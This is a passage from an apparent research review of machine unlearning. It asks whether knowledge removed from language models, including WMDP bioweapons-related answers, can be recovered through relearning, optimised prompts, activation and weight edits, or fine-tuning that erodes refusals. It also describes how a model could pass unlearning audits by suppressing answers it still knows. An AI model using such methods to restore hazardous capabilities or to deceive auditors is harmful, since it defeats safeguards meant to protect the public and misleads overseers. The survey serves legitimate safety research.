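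Prompts can carry information too. In one published attack on a model unlearned with RMU, an optimised string of 100 tokens raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to about 55 per cent. Feng and colleagues compared two quantities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the string can encode

$$100\times\log_2 32{,}000\approx 1500 \text{ bits}.$$

Specifying the right option for 55 per cent of roughly 1,300 four-option questions takes about $1300\times 2\times 0.55 = 1430$ bits. The string therefore has enough capacity to hold the answers, but this does not show that it does.

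The researchers also tested whether a prompt could help a model that had not undergone unlearning. They trained a small Llama model until it had memorised the biology test, then used it to optimise a string on seven of the questions. Putting that string before the questions raised the accuracy of the ordinary version of the model from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject answers, but the experiment does not rule out that the string also helped the model use knowledge it already had.

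The objection is strong against tests that train on the forget set and against tests on TOFU that rely on multiple-choice scores, but it is weaker against Deeb and Roger. The birthdays they use are random, so they contain no regularities to exploit, and the model that had never seen them gained little from training on $T$. The same check is not possible for years and exam questions, because the model has already read about them, so some leakage between $T$ and $V$ could remain. But that leakage would have to be very large to explain recovery rates of 88 per cent.

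Feng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Łucki and co-workers used RMU to cut accuracy on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 per cent. They then trained the model on five examples from the retain set, and accuracy returned to 62.4 per cent. This recovery is hard to explain as new learning, because five examples of other material cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions. The experiments in the next section go further by giving the same training to a reference model.

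### Letters, text and the quality of recovered answers

All of these scores depend on what counts as an answer. A tester can check which letter, A to D, the model gives the highest probability, or compare the probabilities it gives to the full text of each option. Feng and colleagues found that relearning restored the original accuracy when they scored letters but not when they scored the text of the options, especially after NPO. The optimised prompt likewise scored 53.9 per cent by letter but 26.3 per cent when the model wrote its answer freely. Multiple-choice scores can therefore make unlearning look less successful than it was, but they can also overstate its success. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) reviewed twelve unlearning methods and concluded that multiple-choice accuracy often does this because it ignores what models write.

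*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a replication on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, looked at the written answers. One of its tests fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, which contains no biology. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 73.2, and on MMLU, which measures general ability.

| Method | Biology before | Biology after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
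|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

Training on mathematics restored 92 per cent of the accuracy lost to RMU without improving general ability. The gain after gradient difference is less informative, because unlearning had severely damaged the whole model and the new training repaired its abilities generally. The NPO model gained 22 points but gave incoherent answers to every question.

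The experimenter also read what two of the models wrote when an intervention changed their answer. The reasoning supported the right option in only 40 per cent of the sampled answers from the RMU model and 47 per cent of those from a variant of RMU. In the others, the model picked the right letter but wrote text that contradicted it or gave no support for it.

On the control questions, which the same two models had answered correctly all along, only 63 and 60 per cent of the answers came with supporting reasoning. Unlearning had evidently damaged the models' explanations in general, so a poor explanation does not prove that a recovered answer was a lucky guess. The percentages also come from small samples and from an intervention that removed one direction from the activations. After the fine-tuning on mathematics, the experimenter made only a smaller, unblinded check and saw a similar pattern.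 The replication supports a more modest reading of benchmark scores, in which some of the recovered accuracy reflects usable knowledge but counting correct letters overstates how much.

### Working the answer out again

A model might also regain lost knowledge by reasoning. Nobody can deduce an invented person's birth year, but a good programmer might reinvent a method for finding the shortest route through a network. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made three models of 4 to 12 billion weights unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They used reinforcement learning to reward readable replies that disclosed nothing about the algorithm. Each model then had to write programs for problems that only that algorithm, or something equally fast, could solve within the time limit. The model could run code and got feedback on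 failed attempts, but its weights did not change.

Without hints, the three models between them recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms. Zhao and colleagues define "recovery rate" as the share of attempts that succeeded, which differs from Deeb and Roger's definition. For Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest routes, the rate was 55 per cent in one Qwen model and 88 per cent in Gemma-4-12B. For Strassen's fast method of multiplying matrices, it was zero in all three models.

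The models succeeded mostly with the simpler algorithms, as one would expect if they were reinventing them. But simple algorithms also often appear in training data, so more knowledge of them may have survived unlearning. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee removal. After unlearning, 28 per cent of test questions about Dijkstra's algorithm still drew some knowledge of it from the Qwen model. The model's later success with that algorithm could come from reasoning, remnants in the weights, or both.

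Failure is just as ambiguous, because a model that cannot produce an algorithm may have lost only the cue it uses to find it. In a separate experiment, the researchers left the weights of four models unchanged and only blocked the models from writing an algorithm's name. The average success rate fell by 23 percentage points, although every model still had all its knowledge.

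## Experiments in which the right answer is known

Most recovery tests are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly what a large model's weights contain. Geologists have a similar problem with natural tracks, which they avoid by making new tracks in a reactor and heating those. Similarly, some machine-learning researchers teach small models facts or images they choose, and train comparison models without that material.

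### Three models with known contents

Kaleem used his invented people to check whether the tests themselves work. He gave each of 156 people a birth city from a list of 12, so a random guess is right about 8 per cent of the time. He trained GPT-2 Small and the larger Qwen3-0.6B on 108 of them, and picked 48 of those for the models to forget. He kept the other 48 of the 156 out of all training, as controls.

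He then compared models whose contents he knew. One had learned about all 108 people and had not undergone unlearning. The reference model had learned about only the 60 people to be kept. He also made suppressed models, which learned about all 108 and then went through NPO with their lower layers frozen. The frozen layers produce the same activations as before, so the cities must still be encoded there even when the outputs don't reveal them. A test therefore can't be used to certify removal unless it can distinguish suppressed models from the reference model.

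Each test gives every forgotten person a score. Kaleem summarised the scores as the chance that a random person's score in the examined model is higher than a random person's score in the reference model. A value of 0.5 means no systematic difference, and values near 0 or 1 mean the two models' scores barely overlap.

The models' answers were useless for this purpose. Accuracy gave values of 0.52 to 0.55, and rewording the questions gave 0.51 to 0.58. Tests that examine the model's internals or retrain it did much better, at 0.65 to 1.00. They included linear probes, the logit lens and a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's. For the relearning test, Kaleem trained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half.

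He then ran the same tests on models that had gone through ordinary NPO or RMU. The table gives the results for Qwen3, except that two of the ranges for suppressed models also include GPT-2 Small. The ranges for the probability of the right city after unlearning include it too.

| Model compared with the reference | Probe, last layer | Logit lens, middle layers | Relearning | Probability of the right city |
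|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed, lower layers frozen | 0.83–0.88 | 0.88–0.99 | 0.65–0.80 | 0.10–0.17 |
| NPO | 0.57–0.62 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.10–0.17 |
| RMU | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.10–0.17 |
| Another reference model | 0.46–0.55 | 0.46–0.55 | not tested | 0.37–0.63 |

Models unlearned with NPO or RMU relearned the cities better than the reference model learned them, even though the cities had seemed to be gone in the probe results. Probe accuracy was 11 to 17 per cent after NPO, 10 per cent after RMU and 10 per cent on the reference model.

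The evidence for this is clearer for RMU, although it comes from a single model. The NPO values of 0.58 to 0.61 are at most 0.03 above the 0.58 that Kaleem got from reworded questions and treats as no separation. He also ran the relearning test on only one reference model, so we don't know how much two reference models would differ. On GPT-2 Small, the two NPO models reached 0.61 and 0.69.

Kaleem compared models at the first point in unlearning where they met three conditions: they got at most 15 per cent of the forgotten cities right, kept at least 80 per cent of their accuracy on the retained ones, and had lost little general fluency. No model trained with gradient difference met all three. On Qwen3, he had to relax the fluency condition to get NPO models from all three random seeds.

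He also tried a cruder test, which checks whether activations for forgotten people moved at least 1.5 times as far as those for the controls. On GPT-2 Small it wrongly rejected LEACE, an editing method that provably removes all the information a linear probe could use, and on Qwen3 it wrongly accepted one of the suppressed models. The size of a change in activations evidently doesn't show whether information was lost.

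Knowing the right answer also helps researchers catch mistakes. An early version of Kaleem's code misplaced the words in some prompts, which made a model that had learned every city appear to have learned only 38 per cent of those in the forget set. Without knowing what the model had learned, a researcher could have mistaken the low score for forgetting.

### How an unreadable fact can come back quickly

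A probe reads activations, while relearning can use anything in the weights. Suppose a model finds a person's birth city in steps, with early layers identifying the name, middle layers retrieving the city and later layers turning it into a word. If unlearning breaks the first step, the city never appears in the activations and no probe can find it. But the weights for the other steps may be intact, and training on a few people's birth cities could repair the first step for everyone. Kaleem similarly suggests that the weights may still be close to those of the model that had learned the cities, but he did not test this.

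Another possibility is that the probe is too simple. Kaleem's probes are linear, which means that they can only add up activations multiplied by fixed numbers. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to follow every step. It takes 16 features, each present in a tenth of the inputs, compresses them into four numbers $h$, and then tries to reconstruct all 16. Its output for a feature B is

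$$\hat{x}_B=\max(0,\;u_B\cdot h+b_B),$$

where $u_B$ is a list of weights and the bias $b_B$ is a constant. Suppose $u_B\cdot h$ is 0.5 when B is present and 0 when it is absent. With a bias of −0.1, the outputs are 0.4 and 0. If training lowers the bias to −0.6, both outputs become 0, although the quantity underneath still distinguishes the two cases.

Samanta and colleagues trained 100 such networks to stop reporting B while keeping the compression stage fixed. They then restored that one bias to its old value. The chance that an input with B produced a higher output than an input without it rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold with a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, the networks detected 36 per cent of the inputs containing B, so the recovery was partial. It also required a saved copy of the earlier bias.

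A different repair replaced the suppressed value with its absolute value. This made the output for B larger when B was present, but the output was usually larger still when B was absent. A tester who checked only inputs containing B would have mistaken this for recovery.

When the compression stage could also change, restoring the bias had no effect, and a linear probe scored 0.511, close to chance. A more flexible decision-tree probe still reached 0.722, compared with 0.931 before suppression, so some information about B remained in a form the linear probe could not use. That information was fragile, as a little random noise in the activations reduced the tree probe to chance too. Something similar could explain Kaleem's results, but a network with 16 features is weak evidence about a language model.

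### An answer that is too unlikely

In Kaleem's experiment, every unlearned model could be identified from the probability it gave the right city, including models in which the probes detected no trace. Unlearning lowers the probability of a person's birth city in particular, while a model that never learned about the person has no tendency to rank that city below the other eleven.

Drops in probability are easiest to compare in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A drop of one nat makes an answer about 2.7 times less likely. On Qwen3, RMU lowered the probability of the right cities to 8 nats below the reference model's, making them about 2,400 times less likely. Hardly any of this was general damage, because probabilities for the control people fell by only about 1 nat. After NPO, probabilities fell by 10 to 15 nats for the control people and by a further 13 to 32 nats beyond that for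 the forgotten people.

Detecting this over-suppression requires a reference model but no access to the unlearned model's weights or activations. Kaleem compared the probability the unlearned model gave each correct city with the probability the reference model gave it, so his figures don't show how often someone could identify the correct city by picking the least likely of the twelve.

He cites Yang and Yeung (2026), *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, as independent confirmation. They report that unlearned models scored forgotten facts 2.82 nats below the never-learned level. But their score is the negative log-likelihood, $-\log p$, which falls as an answer becomes more probable, so the forgotten facts were about 17 times as probable as facts the models had never learned. Yang and Yeung interpret this gap as knowledge that unlearning left behind, which is the opposite of over-suppression.

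Their experiment used nine models with 360 million to 1.7 billion weights and repeated the training five times for each. Every model learned four invented facts to be forgotten and four to be kept, and a matching reference model had the same training without the facts to be forgotten. Yang and Yeung then produced 820 unlearned models. A common test compares an unlearned model's outputs with the reference model's on the wordings used in training. The gap of 2.82 nats appeared when they asked models that did well on this test about the same facts in new words.

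A separate result does agree with Kaleem. Gradient ascent and NPO often made the forgotten facts far less likely than the reference model did, so both errors occur. Of the models produced by methods that train on particular wordings, including gradient ascent and NPO, 77 to 87 per cent failed a test for retained knowledge on new wordings.

Yang and Yeung also ran the tests on their reference models. Rebuilding a reference model from the same data could shift the score of a single fact by about 0.9 nats in a typical model family and 2.9 in the noisiest. A test can't reasonably require an unlearned model to match the reference more closely than another reference would. Under one set of fixed pass thresholds, only 1 of the 45 reference models passed.

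A relative test, which compares forgotten facts with similar facts that the model never learned, worked better. It rejected all 45 models that had not undergone unlearning and accepted 44 of the 45 reference models. On TOFU, however, it rejected every unlearned model. TOFU's answers can be partly guessed from their style, so even a reference model assigns them much higher probability than answers to unfamiliar questions.

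Yang and Yeung also tried to fool the tests deliberately. They took models with all their knowledge intact and subtracted 10 from the scores of the tokens in the answers the models were supposed to have forgotten. Of these 45 models, 28 passed the relative test and 12 passed every test based on outputs. They conclude that detecting such a model requires either relearning or access to its internals.

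### Forgotten photographs that return

The cleanest relearning tests use image classifiers. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget 500 specific photographs of aeroplanes but still recognise aeroplanes in general.

Unlearning an ordinary photograph of an aeroplane removes little, because a model trained without it will still recognise the aeroplane from thousands of similar pictures. Models retrained without the typical photographs classified nearly all of them correctly, and so did the unlearned models after relearning. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore concentrated on atypical photographs, which a classifier tends to get right only if it has trained on them. A reference model retrained without those photographs got about half of them right.

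Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to around 50 per cent. One of them was SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from those of the original model. The researchers then trained the models for ten more passes through the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100 per cent. The reference model's accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent after the same extra training.

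Because the reference model did not improve, the new training cannot have supplied the answers. Most of what the unlearned models regained must have come from their own weights.

Other tests did not detect the remaining trace. Rounding the weights did not restore the model's knowledge of the photographs, although rounding can restore facts in language models. In another standard test, an observer uses a model's losses to judge whether it was trained on a given photograph. The observer was right 52 per cent of the time for both SCRUB and the reference model, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

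The results were less striking on Imagenette, a collection of larger pictures. SCRUB had left accuracy on the pictures to be forgotten at 86 per cent, so it had removed little, and further training raised accuracy to 93 per cent. The reference model's accuracy fell from 68 to 64 per cent.

Siddiqui and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the weights of the original and unlearned models to find out why some methods resisted recovery better than others. SCRUB and other vulnerable methods had moved the weights very little, while more resistant methods had generally moved them further.

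Another test mixed the original model's weights with those of each of the other models in varying proportions. Some mixtures of the original and retrained models performed badly, which suggests that the two models solve the task in different ways. Mixtures of the original and SCRUB models showed no such drop in performance. The distance between the weights was a better predictor of how hard the unlearning was to reverse than the presence of a drop. Distance also seems to contribute to that resistance, because unlearning was harder to reverse when the method was designed to push the weights further away, though the resulting models were somewhat less accurate on new images.

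A linear model gives an idea of how training on other material can restore what a network has lost. Let $w_0$ be the original weights and $w_1$ the weights after unlearning. In a linear network, all the weights that give correct answers on the retained data form a flat surface. Suppose that $w_0$ lies on it. Training on the retained data moves $w_1$ to the nearest point on the surface, $w_2$, and by Pythagoras's theorem

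$$\|w_2-w_0\|^2=\|w_1-w_0\|^2-\|w_2-w_1\|^2.$$

The weights end up closer to the original ones, which often improves the forgotten answers too. This happens only if unlearning also disturbed the retained answers. Otherwise $w_1$ is already on the surface and the training has nothing to correct. Real classifiers are not linear, so the calculation is only a sketch.

This phenomenon was known before research on unlearning began. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1996) showed that when a neural network recalled one set of associations imperfectly, training it on an unrelated set could usually improve that recall. The paper attributed this to the large number of dimensions in which weights can move.

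But further training does not always restore what a network has lost. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes a language model that was edited to stop producing a planted secret, then trained for 50 steps on background text. The secret's probability stayed below 0.3 per cent. Training on the secret itself brought it back in a single step, and a probe could read the secret perfectly throughout.

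Samanta and colleagues further trained their small network on only the other 15 outputs, with no penalty on the hidden feature B, and B's contribution to the compressed numbers shrank to about an eightieth of its size. B was unrelated to the other features and interfered with their reconstruction, so training reduced it. When the researchers kept B out of the inputs, its contribution did not shrink. The result may differ from the aeroplane classifier's because whatever helps that classifier with odd photographs of aeroplanes also helps with the retained pictures, but neither experiment tests this.

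### The same outputs from different starting weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes experiments that separate a model's present outputs from its history. The researchers trained one model with the forget set and a reference model without it. They then trained the first model to copy the reference model's outputs until the two nearly matched. As a control, they trained a randomly initialized model to copy the same outputs.

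All three models now behaved almost identically on the data used for copying. When the researchers trained them on the forget set, the model that had learned it before learned it much faster than the other two, with both arithmetic and language data. The control rules out the copying process as the cause, so the advantage must have come from the first model's starting weights. Comparing the models' outputs would not have revealed this advantage, even if the outputs had matched perfectly.

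### Savings after ordinary forgetting

Psychologists have long used relearning to detect memories that people can't recall. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and learned them again after a delay. If a list took time $L$ at first and $L_t$ after a delay $t$, his measure of savings was

$$Q(t)=\frac{L-L_t}{L}.$$

After one day, Ebbinghaus's savings were about 34 per cent, so a list that had taken 100 minutes to learn would take about 66 to relearn. Murre and Dros (2015) obtained similar results in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* from one person who spent 70 hours on the task.

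Savings have a simple interpretation if learning adds to a memory's strength at a steady rate. If a fraction $f$ of the strength remains after a delay, relearning only has to supply the rest, so $L_t=(1-f)L$ and the savings equal $f$. Murre and Chessa (2022) point out in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* that this result doesn't depend on how well the person first learned the list. If learning is not steady, however, savings of 34 per cent don't mean that 34 per cent of the memory is left.

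Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, looked for savings in speech-recognition models. They wanted to imitate children adopted into another country, who lose their first language but can later relearn its sounds unusually fast. They trained models on German, for example, and then switched abruptly to French. After 4,000 steps of French, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9 per cent. It was 25.4 per cent when the audio was scrambled, so the models were by then predicting German words almost entirely from the words before them. They eventually became as good at French as models trained only on French.

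When trained on German again, these models reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than French models that had never been trained on German. They also needed 12.8 per cent fewer steps than models that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from the earlier training in German specifically, rather than from earlier training in any language.

The remnants of German were mainly in the first four of the twelve layers that process the sound. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that changing these layers would disrupt the later ones, which depend on them. To test this, they swapped groups of layers between models with and without early German. Swapping the earliest layers reduced the advantage the most. They write in the abstract that the advantage disappeared, but in the introduction they claim only that a significant fraction of it did.

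On average, the internal similarity to German models peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 steps of training on the first language and then declined slightly, so a longer first exposure did not always leave a stronger trace. Models that went from English to French were an exception to this pattern.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested whether savings, meaning faster relearning, can be specific to a single fact. A model that has learned "Myrorak's element is zoridium" might relearn it faster just because both words are familiar. Zhou therefore taught control models that Myrorak has a certain registry code and that Dalooq's element is zoridium, which made both words familiar without pairing them. Other models learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All the models then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made them partly forget the old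 ones.

The models that had learned the correct pairing regained it faster than the controls. They saved about 0.7 of a training step, or 18 per cent of the roughly four steps that a completely new fact required. Learning a wrong element gave no advantage, so familiarity with the question was not enough to produce the saving. The main weakness is that forgetting was incomplete, as the models still slightly favoured the right answer before relearning. The saving remained after Zhou's statistical corrections for this, but he could not produce complete forgetting without wrecking the model.

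Savings count as residual capability, but savings this small would be of little use to an attacker. Restoring German would still take German recordings and about 86 per cent of the training. The classifiers that forgot photographs are more worrying because they recovered without any of the forgotten data. Knowledge of German and of Zhou's facts faded only because the models learned other things, whereas the classifiers were trained to forget the photographs.

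### Small models and invented facts

Researchers can know the right answer in these experiments largely because the models are small. Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers have about 11 or 21 million weights, Plantinga and colleagues' speech models 109 million, and Kaleem's language models 124 and 596 million. Zhou's model has 1.5 billion, and Yang and Yeung's largest has 1.7 billion. Companies deploy language models that can be hundreds of times larger, which makes training a matching reference model impractical.

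Recovery may be at least as easy in large models. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that, in certain neural network models, relearning some associations becomes increasingly likely to restore others as the number of weights grows. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that unlearning changes each weight in a large language model very little, which would leave the model close to the original. They found the same pattern of recovery in their larger classifier, but it was only twice the size of the smaller one.

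The material is also unlike most of what developers want to remove. An invented person's birth city is an isolated, one-word fact that the model learned in a brief final round of training. Deeb and Roger's results with invented birthdays suggest that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from a model's main training.

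## Evidence from safety fine-tuning

Developers rarely unlearn dangerous knowledge from a model's main training and more often rely on safety fine-tuning, which only teaches the model to refuse. This makes safety fine-tuning a useful comparison, because if knowledge returns as easily after unlearning as after safety fine-tuning, the unlearning probably only hid it too.

The two kinds of training can look almost the same on paper. *Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, is a common method of safety fine-tuning that uses pairs of replies to one prompt, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Let $\rho_+$ and $\rho_-$ be the current probabilities of the two replies, each divided by its probability before this training. DPO minimises the average of

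$$\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\rho_-}{\rho_+}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Setting $\rho_+$ to 1 in the DPO loss removes the preferred reply and gives the NPO loss, up to a constant factor. DPO makes a refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer, while NPO only makes the harmful answer less likely.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to count letters in artificial strings. They then fine-tuned the networks to count only the letter b, in strings that often contained exactly one more b than a, so a network could count the a's and add one. The researchers call such a small addition to an old ability a wrapper. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons revived the original ability. Larger learning rates sometimes changed the underlying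 ability as well.

They also trained small language models to write children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Two of the six fine-tuned models wrote twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same rate as a control model that had never been trained on a story with a twist. The researchers then trained all the models to write twists. After 300 steps, those two models wrote twists in 69 and 81 per cent of their stories and the control in 44 per cent, though the control reached 81 per cent by step 3,000.

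The control makes this a proper test of residual capability, but the sample is small. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from about 16 stories. The other four models still wrote twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories after fine-tuning, so the ability was hardly hidden in those models.

### Toxic language after preference training

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what DPO does to toxic language in GPT-2 Medium. In part of each layer, every neuron $i$ adds a fixed list of numbers $v_i$ to the activations, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires, $m_i$. The total contribution is

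$$\sum_i m_i v_i.$$

Some of these lists make insults and obscenities more likely. The researchers trained the model to prefer harmless continuations to toxic ones, and its average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The training hardly changed the toxic lists. It made small changes across many layers, which shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons fired less. When the researchers made seven of those neurons easier to activate, without further training, the score rose to 0.458.

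Later work has corrected part of this explanation. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, examined GPT-2 Medium and three newer models. In each original model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. In Llama-3.1-8B this lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO itself had lowered it to 0.241. Across the four models, the toxic neurons accounted for 2.5 to 24 per cent of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts in all the other neurons, of which roughly half pushed towards toxicity and half away from it.

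So the change is more widely spread than Lee and colleagues thought, and it doesn't much resemble the compact wrappers in the counting networks. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the weights barely move, but that alone doesn't prove that an ability survives, since many small changes could add up to a real loss. Reactivating the toxic neurons is better evidence, but that result comes from a small, old model.

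### Where post-trained models keep facts

Toxicity is also a way of writing rather than a body of knowledge. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied factual knowledge by comparing Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the model's activations at one word and one layer with those from a matching true statement about Paris. If this made the model more likely to call the false statement true, the copied activations carried relevant knowledge.

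Repeating this for every word and layer produced a map of where the knowledge is located. For Llama, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, but the direction in the activations that controls refusal changed. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) similarly found that safety fine-tuning makes Llama models separate safe from unsafe requests more clearly in their activations.

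These results fit the idea that safety fine-tuning adds a decision about whether to answer and leaves the answer in place. But Du and colleagues set the weaker half of every map to zero before comparing them, which may have made the maps look more alike. They also tested only harmless facts that the models hadn't been trained to withhold.

### Comparing the two on the same model

The most direct comparison is by Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They tried to recover answers to the WMDP biology questions from versions of Zephyr-7B treated with RMU, NPO or DPO. The original model got 64.4 per cent right, and guessing would give about 25. The table shows percentage accuracy after each attempt.

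| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading intermediate layers with the logit lens | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| A little further training | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing a direction from the activations at each layer | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Adding an optimised text before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Removing a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

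Feng and colleagues cite the 62.4 per cent figure for RMU, but that result came from further training on examples from the forget set, not the retain set, so some new learning could have contributed. The correction makes little difference, because training on a similarly small sample from the retain set still brought accuracy to 61.6 per cent.

Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods "are not different from safety training". Their results support this best for RMU. The logit lens recovered almost none of the answers from the RMU model, but every other recovery method got more from it than from the DPO model. NPO did better than DPO in every recovery test, and the researchers say it "shows signs of deep unlearning". However, NPO reduced accuracy on the general MMLU questions from 58.1 to 52.1 per cent, while RMU reduced it to 57.1. Even so, training on a larger sample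 of retained material fully restored the biology answers in all three models.

The design may make the methods look more alike than they usually are. The researchers trained the DPO model on questions about the subjects they wanted to remove, with a refusal as the preferred reply and the correct answer as the rejected one. This is close to unlearning, as expected from the formulas above. Ordinary safety fine-tuning covers many kinds of harmful request and need not target particular answers.

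Later work mostly supports the conclusion for standard methods. Deeb and Roger's high recovery rates agree with it. Shankar and colleagues reviewed three families of unlearning methods up to mid-2026 and found none that achieves true forgetting, although a review is not a new test. But in Song and colleagues' collection, the most deeply unlearned models regained almost nothing. And in the replication on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model trained to say "I don't know", which was the most like a safety-trained model, regained far less than the RMU model did. The name of a method is evidently a poor guide to how well a particular model will resist recovery.

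### Models as springs

Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation that competes with the comparison to fission tracks. They argue that models are elastic, meaning that after alignment (training to behave as developers intend), a model tends to return towards its pretrained state when it is trained further.

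Their argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, so it does best by favouring the largest dataset. Suppose someone adds a little new data. Let $|D_i|$ be the size of an earlier dataset and $\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the resulting change in the mismatch between the model's distribution and that dataset's. Ji and colleagues derive

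$$F \propto |D_i|\,\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_\theta\,\|\,P_{D_i}),$$

where $F$ is the same for every dataset. This has the form of Hooke's law for two springs joined end to end. Both feel the same force, so the stiff one stretches less. Pretraining data acts as the stiff spring and alignment data as the weak one. If there is 10,000 times more pretraining data, the disturbance increases the mismatch with the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as much.

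Heat shortens a fission track and no later heating lengthens it, so knowledge that behaved like a track would never return unless it was taught again. A stretched spring returns towards its original length, and the recoveries after both unlearning and safety fine-tuning look more like this. But a spring recoils as soon as it is released, whereas a model's weights stay the same until someone trains it again.

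Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. To show that models resist alignment, they saved three versions of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on text written by later ones, and vice versa. Training later versions on text from earlier ones gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.0002. This is weak evidence, because the two directions use different texts and the earlier versions may write more predictable text.

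The other prediction, rebound, is that a more strongly aligned model reverts faster. The researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the good examples started out better but ended up worse. The early drop was also steeper in larger models (sizes ranged from 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining.

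Training a model on bad behaviour pushes it towards bad behaviour whether or not anything pulls it back, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of any such pull. Ji and colleagues name their assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset as the main limitation of their theory. Their theorem also describes a model trained on all the data together, so it doesn't account for the order of training, although developers align a model after pretraining it.

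*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples furthest from an aligned model's own predictions do the most to trigger the return.

### A record that outlasts the behaviour

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the pull of new data from the model's own tendency to rebound. Let $p$ be the probability that a model gives an aligned reply. Let $a_i$ be the share of each reply among the aligned ones, and $b_j$ the share of each among the rest. In the simplest version of their theory, the rebound is proportional to

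$$-p\sum_i a_i^2+(1-p)\sum_j b_j^2.$$

A negative sum pulls the model away from alignment. Suppose $p$ is 0.9 and the other replies are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the model always refuses in the same words, the sum is −0.89. If it uses ten refusals equally often, the sum is −0.08. Training that teaches a single refusal should therefore be easier to undo than training that teaches several.

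The experiments were consistent with this. Models trained on one fixed refusal lost their safety behaviour faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. That result avoids the main weakness of the earlier rebound experiment. Models trained to misbehave also rebounded, and soon stopped misbehaving when the researchers trained them on good answers. This suggests that models tend to return to their earlier state, whether it was better or worse.

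They then tested whether safety training leaves traces after it is reversed. They trained Gemma-2-2B to give safe replies for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then reversed the training until its rate of safe replies was within half a percentage point of where it began. The reversed models still gave the old safe replies a higher probability than the starting model did. Averaged over three runs, the probability per token was about 26 per cent higher after 128 steps of the original training and 40 per cent higher after 1,024. Models trained for longer at first also relearned the behaviour faster.

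Here a trace and a residual capability appear together, and the trace reflects how long the original training lasted. An ideal spring that has returned to its old length retains no such trace, and Huang and colleagues point out that a pull towards the pretrained state can't explain the trace by itself. There was no control model that had only the reverse training. Some of the gap from the starting model could therefore come from practice with similar prompts and replies, although that would not obviously explain why longer original training left a larger gap.

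Huang and colleagues suggest that unlearning could work the same way. It might make a model less likely to reveal a fact without changing the relative probabilities of the replies that do reveal it, so later training could bring those replies back. They have not tested this on unlearned models. Their theory also leaves out RMU and covers only knowledge gained through fine-tuning, not the dangerous knowledge that models pick up in their main training.

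## Removal methods that resist relearning

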